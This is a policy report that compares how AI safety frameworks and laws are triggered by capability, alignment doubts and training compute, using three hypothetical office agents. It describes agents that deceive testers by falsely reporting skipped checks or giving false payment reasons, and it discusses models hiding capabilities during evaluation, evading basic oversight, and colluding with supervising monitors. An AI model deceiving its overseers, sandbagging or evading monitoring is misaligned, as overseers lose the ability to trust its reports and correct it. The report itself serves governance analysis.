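# Capability thresholds and alignment doubts as triggers in AI safety rules

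## What sets off a safety duty, and three agents to test the rules on

AI safety rules are requirements on the people who build and release AI models, meant to prevent severe harm. Some are laws, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps developers can take to show that they comply with the EU law. Other rules are frameworks that developers write for themselves, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability, such as helping a novice make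 a known biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards.

Developers can at least try to measure a model's size and its dangerous abilities. A model's aims are harder to establish, and a developer may finish testing without knowing them. Whether this lack of knowledge has any practical effect depends on how the rules combine.

### The parts of a rule

A safety rule has a scope, a trigger, a duty and a consequence. In a fire code, for example, the scope might be buildings open to the public, and the trigger might be that a building holds more than 200 people. Once an inspector establishes that a hall holds that many, its owner has a duty to provide a second exit. If the owner fails to, the consequence is that the inspector can close the hall. The rule doesn't apply to a hall for 150 people, even if the inspector is very worried about its wiring.

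OpenAI's framework has the same structure. Its scope is any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't already address. One trigger is the "High" level of biological and chemical capability, where a model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company's duty is then to tighten security and to have safeguards against misuse in place before external release. The consequence is that the model stays unreleased until the safeguards suffice, though OpenAI's own leadership decides whether they do and may accept whatever risk remains.

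The European arrangement has nested triggers. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) gives the scope as models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit of training computation. Planning to put such a model on the market is enough to trigger a full assessment, in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. The assessment includes risk tiers, each with its own safeguards. A developer who finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead.

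The definition of a trigger also includes how sure someone must be before it counts as met. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators in Europe and California, that it has treated models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. So doubt can already set off a duty, provided the doubt is about what a model can do.

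Some proposals lack a part. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a limit. This plan has a trigger and a duty but no consequence yet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

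### Ability, tendency and access

A company bookkeeper, for example, knows the payment system well enough to pay a false invoice to herself. This is a capability, which *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. She has never done this and shows no inclination to, which is a fact about her propensity, or what she tends to do when she has the choice. Likewise, a model may know how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. Not every propensity concerns aims. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate (to produce false statements fluently) as its example of a propensity.

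A model is misaligned if it pursues aims, or tends to behave in ways, that its developer and users did not intend. It need not be malicious. If the manager tells the bookkeeper to cut the number of late payments, she might start backdating them, which improves the figures in a way nobody wanted. We can also talk about a model's aims without a theory of its inner life. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count a system as having a goal if attributing the goal helps to predict what the system tends to do. Samwald and colleagues list misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate propensities, alongside power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems and what they call lawlessness.

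Alignment doubt exists when the evidence neither shows nor rules out that a model is misaligned. An auditor who finds two unexplained altered dates in the ledger has this kind of doubt about the bookkeeper. Such doubt is probably normal for frontier models. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a spectrum. The worst current cases are models that conceal information or take harmful actions because doing so advances an objective that someone assigned or that the model learned. At the far end would be a model with a durable objective incompatible with human safety or control, but studies have not demonstrated one in any deployed frontier model. A developer whose model has concealed something in a test can neither infer a lasting hostile aim from that nor rule one out.

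Access means the tools, permissions, data and money that a deployment gives a model. Some frameworks call these affordances. A bookkeeper with signing authority over the company account has more access than a colleague who only keeps the ledger, even if the two are equally skilled and honest. Access is also much of what separates an AI agent from a bare language model. Developers build a scaffold around the model, software that feeds it information and carries out its outputs as commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that such an agent, given a keyboard and mouse, could in principle take any action a remote worker can.

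Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the bookkeeper's office, the firm would try to dismiss her, discover that only she has the passwords, and see the payments continue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control more widely, to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Under that definition, an agent with a payment account could cause a loss of control without knowing anything about weapons.

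In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI distinguishes harm that a malicious user causes through a model from harm that a misaligned model causes, and pairs them with different safeguards. Against malicious users, the company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, and restrict who gets access. Against a misaligned model, it can supervise the model's actions, limit its permissions, or produce evidence that its values are sound. The two categories can overlap when an outsider subverts an agent and uses it to cause harm, a case OpenAI groups with misaligned models.

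With misuse, a developer can assume bad intentions, since some users will have them. The developer still has to find out whether the model can help those users, which partly explains why capability became the usual trigger. When the harm would come from the model itself, nobody knows whether the model has bad intentions.

### Where evidence about aims can enter a rule

Evidence about alignment can trigger a rule, be something the rule requires a developer to examine, or be a reason to relax safeguards after something else has triggered the rule.

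The bookkeeper's employer could write a policy of any of these kinds. Under a suspension policy, she loses her signing authority if there is an unexplained discrepancy, and gets it back once someone explains it. Under an audit policy, every bookkeeper is audited every year, and the auditor must look at conduct as well as sums. Under a countersignature policy, anyone who signs for more than €10,000 also needs a colleague's signature, but this requirement ends after ten clean years.

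Now the auditor finds the two altered dates. Under the suspension policy, she stops signing today. Under the audit policy, the dates go into a report, and what follows depends on who reads it. Under the countersignature policy, nothing changes, and she still needs a colleague's signature only if she signs for large sums.

Alignment evidence is a trigger in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing instances of misalignment. The company published it in September 2026 with six reports on behaviour from the preceding six months. The process starts with an observed instance, so a general inability to vouch for a model is apparently not enough. Other passages that resemble alignment triggers also depend on capability. In the *Preparedness Framework*, the "Undermining Safeguards" category covers a model's ability and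 propensity to act against the safeguards on it, for instance by deceiving people or colluding with the models that supervise it. The framework requires safeguards that hold up against that behaviour only if the model already has High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

The European Code is the clearest example of a rule that requires developers to examine alignment. Samwald and colleagues include propensities among the things model evaluations are meant to assess, and developers must describe them in a report to the EU's AI Office. The consequences of a worrying finding are much less fixed. Developers must define their risk tiers by capabilities, and the tiers "may additionally incorporate" propensities. Developers must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, so doubt about a model's aims could change a decision. Whether it does depends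 largely on the criteria each developer writes.

OpenAI has since moved towards reviewing models at fixed points. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from internal use to external release, and a demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The move to the next stage triggers the review whatever the model's abilities, though reviewers weigh abilities and access when they judge whether the protections suffice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an earlier check: developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe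 in a stated setting, but OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now.

In another part of the *Preparedness Framework*, evidence of alignment is a reason to relax safeguards. If a model has high cyber capability, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before using it internally at large scale. It can meet this requirement by establishing one or more of five claims. One of them, "Value Alignment", is that the model applies human values in novel settings and has shown minimal signs of deception or scheming. The better the evidence for that claim, the less OpenAI has to rely on oversight and restricted permissions. If the evidence is in doubt, OpenAI can still use the other four claims. The requirement covers only some models because, as the April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted, cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.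 These details may change, since OpenAI was preparing a new version by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Altman and Brockman's proposal is similar. Its trigger is a capability limit, and the criteria for passing the first limit would centre on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is evidence about whether people can watch a model, and a model could score well on it while its aims were still in doubt. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman justify tying the limit to capability by arguing that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand.

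### Agents A, B and C

Because the rules differ so much, this report compares them by testing them on three hypothetical agents. In each case, the developer has finished training the agent and wants to sell it to businesses as an office worker. Each agent would have an email account, authority to make payments and full access to the company's records. None gives meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks.

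Each has also deceived its testers. In some runs the agent reported doing checks it had skipped, or gave a false reason for a payment, and nobody at the developer has been able to explain why. The cause might be a quirk of training, confusion, or an aim no one intended. The testers ran the whole agent, with working tools and realistic tasks. That matters because Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a bare model's answers about hypothetical situations are unlikely to show how an agent built on the same model would act. No one outside the developer has been harmed.

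| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Competent office assistant, below expert level | Weeks of expert business work alone, none of it software | Same as B |
| Stealth (getting round basic oversight unnoticed) | Poor | Strong | Strong |
| Situational awareness (finding out and using facts about its own training, testing and deployment) | Basic | Strong | Strong |
| Developer | Large company, revenue in the billions of dollars | Same company as A | Small firm, revenue of a few million dollars |
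| Training computation | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | About 10^24 FLOP |
| Unexplained deception in testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access | Email, payments, company records | Email, payments, company records | Email, payments, company records |

A and B differ only in ability, so if a rule treats them differently, ability is the reason. B and C differ only in who made them and how much computation it took. The small firm trained C from scratch, so no larger developer's duties apply to it.

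Agent A resembles systems that already exist and roughly fits the lowest loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, while B belongs somewhere in the upper two. B is more artificial. Real models that can work alone for weeks will often be good at software too, so a cyber threshold might apply to them before anyone examined their aims. B's work excludes software to avoid this. C is the least realistic of the three at present, since abilities like B's have so far taken a great deal of computation, but it shows how much of a rule's reach depends on size alone.

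We check whether each rule would stop or slow each agent before deployment. A rule stops an agent if the developer may not release it until something changes, and slows it if the developer must do extra work first. A rule can do either for reasons unrelated to the agent's aims, as when every large developer must publish a report on every large model. We can tell whether doubt about alignment matters by imagining a twin of each agent with the same abilities, access and developer but a clean test record. If a rule treats the two alike, the doubt made no difference.

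## Why rules are built on what a model can do

The unexplained deception shared by Agents A, B and C would have mattered more under the earliest proposals for safety rules, which asked developers to test a model's aims as well as its abilities. Within about two years, ability had become the usual trigger for a developer's duties. Evidence about aims is now mostly something a developer can use to help meet those duties.

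### How ability became the trigger

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed two kinds of test. Testers would use dangerous capability evaluations to check whether a model is able to cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and alignment evaluations to check whether it has the propensity to do so. For example, they would check whether the model pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power or resists being shut down.

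Besides weapons and cyber-offence, their list of nine dangerous capabilities included deception, long-horizon planning and situational awareness, all of which Agent B has. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. Before deploying such a model, the developer would need strong controls against misuse and strong assurance, from alignment tests, that the model would behave as intended. So ability already decided which models needed the most scrutiny, but a developer who couldn't vouch for a model's aims was not supposed to release it.

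Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, turned part of this into company policy that September. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had suggested the idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and set a capability threshold for each. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

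In assigning a level, Anthropic deliberately disregarded whether a model's safety training would make it refuse harmful requests. A thief could probably remove that training by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on chosen examples) for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic raised alignment only in a tentative sketch of level 4, which might require an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine the company's safety measures. The company thought that in 2023 it was generally impossible to produce affirmative evidence of a model's safety.

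Around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. A company could have kept that promise with a threshold based on a model's aims, but the form that spread was the if-then commitment, which is based on capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, gives the formula: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's was the first such framework, and it and its successors became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

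X covers one half of the 2023 proposal and Y covers the other. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests six candidates for X, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and the automation of AI research. The candidates for Y include "assurance against rogue AI", meaning a credible plan to prevent, detect or counter power-seeking by a misaligned model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, has the same structure. It let the company deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, with no further condition about the model's aims.

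A rule could instead be triggered by signs of misalignment. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a commitment someone might have written in 2020, to pause development if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have since done this or nearly done so. All three of our agents would have met that condition.

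### The argument from inability

A model that could not do serious harm even if it tried is safe whatever its goals are. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Similarly, an employer doesn't need to find out whether an intern is honest if the intern has no access to money. The argument is probably the best reason to base rules on ability, because it lets a developer release a weak model without determining what its goals are, which nobody knows how to do.

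The argument is easier to test when written as a product:

*Expected harm = P(misaligned) × P(serious harm, given misalignment, ability and access) × severity*

The first factor is the probability that the model is misaligned. The second is the probability that a misaligned model with this ability and access would do serious harm. Severity is how bad that harm would be. Harm from malicious users would need a separate calculation. The figures in this table are invented and cover one year of use.

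| Model | P(misaligned) | P(serious harm) if misaligned | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, above a capability threshold | 0.1% | 20% | €50 billion | €10 million |
| Doubtful, just below the threshold | 30% | 5% | €2 billion | €30 million |
| Doubtful, hardly any dangerous ability, one copy | 30% | 0.0001% | €2 billion | €600 |
| The same model, 100,000 copies | 30% | 9.5% | €2 billion | €57 million |

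With these numbers, the doubtful model below the threshold has three times the expected harm of the trusted model above it, yet a pure capability rule puts safeguards only on the trusted one. But if the trusted model's chance of being misaligned were 1% instead of 0.1%, its expected harm would be €100 million, more than the doubtful model's. Nobody can currently estimate that chance to within a factor of ten, so a defender of capability thresholds can fairly object that the first column is guesswork.

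The rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues replaces the guesswork with a worst-case assumption by setting the first factor to 1. The trusted model then comes out at €10 billion and the doubtful one at €100 million, and a rule based only on ability ranks them correctly. That seems right if the developer knows nothing about either model's aims, but wrong if its testers have caught one of the models lying. A capability threshold applies the worst-case assumption only to models above the line. Models below it are, in effect, presumed to have good aims, even when there is evidence against them.

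The inability argument works in the third row of the table. A one-in-a-million chance of serious harm makes the expected harm so small that raising the probability of misalignment from 30% to 100% would only increase it from €600 to €2,000. Doubt about a model's aims matters little when the second factor is close to zero.

Suppose the developer sells 100,000 copies, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%, even though the model is no more capable. In practice, the copies probably wouldn't be independent, since copies of one model will tend to fail in the same situations. That makes both a year without incidents and a year with many incidents more likely, but if the damage simply adds up, the average hardly changes. The harm could be greater if the copies cooperate. Anthropic warned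 in its 2023 policy that the abilities of a large collection of models working together could be hard to predict.

Access has a similar effect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, notes that a model with internet access is more capable, including at causing harm, and so probably needs more stringent evaluation. Shevlane and colleagues add that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply an ability that a model lacks. Our three agents can all make payments and send email, so even Agent A, which has little expertise, could in principle hire an expert.

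A defender can reply that this kind of harm is ordinary fraud, and that society copes with fraud. Karnofsky makes roughly this point when he explains which capabilities he left out. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. An AI system good at fraud might not qualify, because early incidents would prompt banks to invest in better detection before the losses grew that large.

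In other words, the model gets caught and people adapt. That is plausible for Agent A, whose stealth is poor, but much less reassuring for B and C, whose stealth is strong, because people can't adapt to incidents they haven't noticed. The Carnegie Endowment primer also concedes that if-then commitments are poorly suited to some risks, particularly those that build up over many small incidents. An office agent that misdirects a little money at each of several thousand firms would pose this kind of risk.

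### Whether ability is easier to measure

A tester needs only one success to show that a model can do something, at least if the model hasn't memorised the answer. While models are weak, failure is informative too, because the tester can set a task much easier than the dangerous one. If a model can't answer textbook questions about pathogens, it is unlikely to guide a novice through making one.

Tests of a model's aims have neither advantage. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the hardest part of their programme to build, because a developer needs assurance about how a model behaves across a very wide range of settings.

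But the advantage in measuring ability shrinks as models improve. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, reported that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests it could run. The company could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the test results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

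Karnofsky had anticipated some of this trouble in 2024. Most tests at the time were far easier than the dangerous task, so they were reassuring only while models failed them. He proposed the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model might pass and still lack the dangerous capability, but there would be no practical way left to check. He argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

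Ability tests raise a further problem for models like B and C, because they work only if the model tries or the testers are good enough at drawing out what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues list the ability to tell testing from deployment as part of situational awareness, and Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that a misaligned model at level 4 might be aware enough to hide its capabilities under some kinds of testing. So a low score from a model with doubtful aims and strong situational awareness is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that nobody has reason to doubt. Interpreting the score then requires a judgment about the model's aims, which testing its ability was meant to avoid.

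A model's capabilities are still easier to measure than its aims. Even in biology, Anthropic knew which tests to run and roughly what a worrying result would look like. But when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic, like OpenAI, applied safeguards as a precaution. Its level 3 safeguards have been active for relevant models since May 2025. These precautions undermine the idea that a trigger needs a clear measurement, and a company could treat doubt about a model's aims the same way.

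Anthropic had a clearer response to biological risks than to doubts about a model's alignment. It could build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, at a cost it found reasonable. There is no equally standard response to a model that lied to its testers for unknown reasons. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps capability thresholds, but in a table of recommendations for the whole industry.

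### Predictable rules and early warning

Developers also want to know in advance what a rule will require of them. A company that expects its models to reach a threshold in two years can start hiring security staff now, and the Carnegie Endowment primer reports Anthropic saying that several of its teams had to do that. A capability threshold can also win support from people who disagree about the danger. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers that Shevlane and colleagues cite, 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. People who expect a dangerous capability soon can support a threshold because it will bring safeguards soon, while people who think the capability will never arrive can accept the same threshold because they expect it to require little more than some testing.

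A rule that reacted to suspicious behaviour would be harder to plan for than one based on capabilities. It could apply to any model at any time, and the developer might not know how to satisfy it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, for example, argues for a pause partly on the grounds that nobody knows which mitigations would be appropriate. If nearly every current model has done something that looks deceptive, a rule that reacts to any such behaviour would stop nearly all of them and give their developers no clear way to resume.

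This is a good objection to a vague trigger, but it has less force against a rule that names particular findings or schedules a review of every model's aims. A developer facing a scheduled review knows when it will happen, even if it can't predict the result. Capability rules have not been perfectly predictable either. In 2024, Google DeepMind published capability thresholds without specifying which safeguards each one required, so the company would decide case by case.

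Another reason to base rules on capabilities is early warning. In 2023, Anthropic compared AI development to a car industry in which each new car model might have a dangerous capability, such as a rocket boost. If nobody can predict these capabilities, it makes sense to check for them often and to act a little before they appear.

Anthropic's first policy did this with a safety buffer. It measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the training computation a model would have needed without recent improvements in method. The company would test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would reach the level of concern. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would then trigger it at the next, after a fourfold increase but before the sixfold increase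 that would bring it to that level.

The buffer depends on abilities arriving gradually, but Shevlane and colleagues caution that some appear only at larger scale, with little sign of them in smaller models. More importantly, a threshold gives warning only of the harm it describes. A biology threshold gives a developer time to prepare for biological weapons, but no warning about Agent A, which has already deceived its testers and would get its payment authority on the first day of deployment.

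### Whether an agent like B could exist

If dangerous abilities always arrived together, much of this would make little practical difference. Any agent capable enough to do serious harm in an office would also cross a weapons or cyber threshold, so the developer would have to add safeguards anyway. Karnofsky's list relies partly on abilities arriving together. He left out some capabilities because another on the list looked like a good proxy or early warning, and he used the automation of AI research to stand in for autonomous research in many other fields.

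This has some merit, since Shevlane and colleagues observe that results on dangerous capabilities will often correlate with a model's overall ability. The link between programming and cyber-offence, which is why B's work excludes software, looks especially close. They describe cyber-offence largely as finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, and good programmers already spend a lot of time finding flaws to fix them.

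In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model without affecting its other knowledge. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They trained some models on all of the data and others on data from which they had filtered material related to biological threats.

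The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms from a list and passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of documents. A small language model then classified the rest by whether they were actually about the dangerous topics. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training.

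The filtered models knew much less about the target topics. They did no better than chance on questions where they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers observed no loss on tests of unrelated subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, around 300 million tokens, and the models substantially resisted learning it. Attackers can usually undo older safeguards, which are added after training, within several hundred steps.

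This suggests that a developer could build an agent that lacks biological weapons knowledge but is otherwise normal, which makes half of Agent B believable. I'd be careful about concluding more than that from it.

The models were small and weaker than others of their size. The tests were multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and none covered weeks-long work such as running an office. Filtered models also answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so an agent with a search tool could recover some of what the filter removed.

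Filtering training data may not change a model's aims. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not on propensities, which a model can show without precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer could remove the knowledge that would trigger a biological threshold and leave the model's tendency to deceive unchanged.

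The same reasoning suggests that cyber ability would be hard to filter out, because it draws on general programming skill rather than a small set of facts. So B is realistic as an agent that lacks biological weapons ability, but less so as one that lacks cyber ability.

B, as specified, would not have triggered stricter measures under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which started this approach. The policy's test for autonomy used five provisional tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and a model reached level 3 if it could do at least half of them. All five were software tasks, such as adding a feature to a web framework or fine-tuning another language model. An agent that can run a company's accounts for weeks but can't program would fail them. If Anthropic had built all three agents, none would have reached level 3, and each would have needed only the standard measures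 for level 2, such as a published description of the model and a policy on acceptable use. An otherwise identical agent with a clean test record would have needed the same measures.

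## Which models the laws cover: training compute and company size

Anthropic could apply its 2023 policy to any model it trained, but a legislature first has to decide which models and developers its law will cover. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all do this mainly with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law covers a model or its developer. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in the three states.

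### The European test

The EU's AI Act also has a lower threshold. The European Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or certain kinds of media. Its developer has fairly light duties, such as complying with copyright law. Only developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control.

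A model can get that status in two ways under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission's *General FAQ* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the second, the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

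The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can contest it. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the developer has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk. Evidence about the model's aims is irrelevant. If Agent A's developer argued that A, a mediocre office assistant, is far less capable than the most advanced models, A's unexplained deception would not count against that argument.

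The rule is less clear for models below the compute threshold. Read literally, Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, however little computation went into it. But the Commission calls this route the "compute threshold condition" in its FAQ, and a small firm would probably assume it was outside the systemic-risk rules until the Commission told it otherwise. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the matter, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

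When the Commission considers designating a model, it uses the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII*, which include the size or quality of the training data, the amount of computation and the number of users. The most important criterion for Agents B and C covers benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to. None of the four laws gives autonomy or tool access this kind of weight anywhere else in its scope test.

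An agent that can work alone for weeks with authority to make payments therefore seems a reasonable candidate for designation. But in the annex, autonomy and tools count as signs of capability or impact, and no criterion concerns what a model tends to do. The Commission could designate Agent C because it is highly autonomous. C's deception might bring it to the scientific panel's attention, but wouldn't count towards any criterion.

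The Act also excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the European market, according to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The three agents' developers want to sell them, so this exclusion wouldn't cover them for long. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or learning that a model will reach it, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

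### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computation.

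The law defines "large" frontier developers as those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only they must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report covering basic facts such as a model's intended uses, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out.

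Revenue is an odd measure of a developer's resources. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model with 10^26 FLOP and still count as small because it had no revenue yet.

New York's legislature rewrote the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* before it took effect, and the act's definitions now follow California's almost word for word. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. Only large frontier developers face fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but smaller ones must still publish and report.

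The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, uses the same two tests. By December 2026 the four laws are at different stages:

| Law | Compute test | Company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP; Commission can designate other models | None | In force for these models since August 2025, with full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
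| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | Signed in July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

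Congress could still override the state laws. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft's own safety duties would apply to developers of the most powerful systems with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would leave out small firms too. President Trump had also ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but that June the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) found no indication that the administration had yet taken a state to court. In late October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed all three state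 laws as enacted.

### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text in its training can estimate which side of a line it falls on:

*Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters after each prediction takes about four more.

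| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 8 trillion | 9.6 × 10^23 | No | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Agent C could be a model like the one in the first row, and Agents A and B could be like the one in the last row. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token would need about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds.

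Developers now do a lot of training after this first stage. California's compute count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and New York and Illinois copied the wording. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than the first stage because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more.

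Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model trains it further on 25 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts. This training adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25, just under the states' threshold. Generating the attempts took another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If that counts, the total is 1.16 × 10^26 and the model is covered. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes both steps, but the state laws don't specify this.

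Distillation is harder to classify. A developer distils a model by training a smaller "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which gives the student much of the teacher's ability with relatively little training compute. Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens, and a student with 70 billion parameters trains on them. Training the student takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while generating the text takes 4 × 10^24, nearly five times as much.

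According to PPC Land, the EU's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, so the European total would include both numbers. That total is still below 10^25. But the guidelines, as interpreted by Technology's Legal Edge, treat a smaller or more efficient variant of a larger model as general-purpose if the larger model was. If the same reasoning applies to systemic risk, the student model would be covered because its teacher is.

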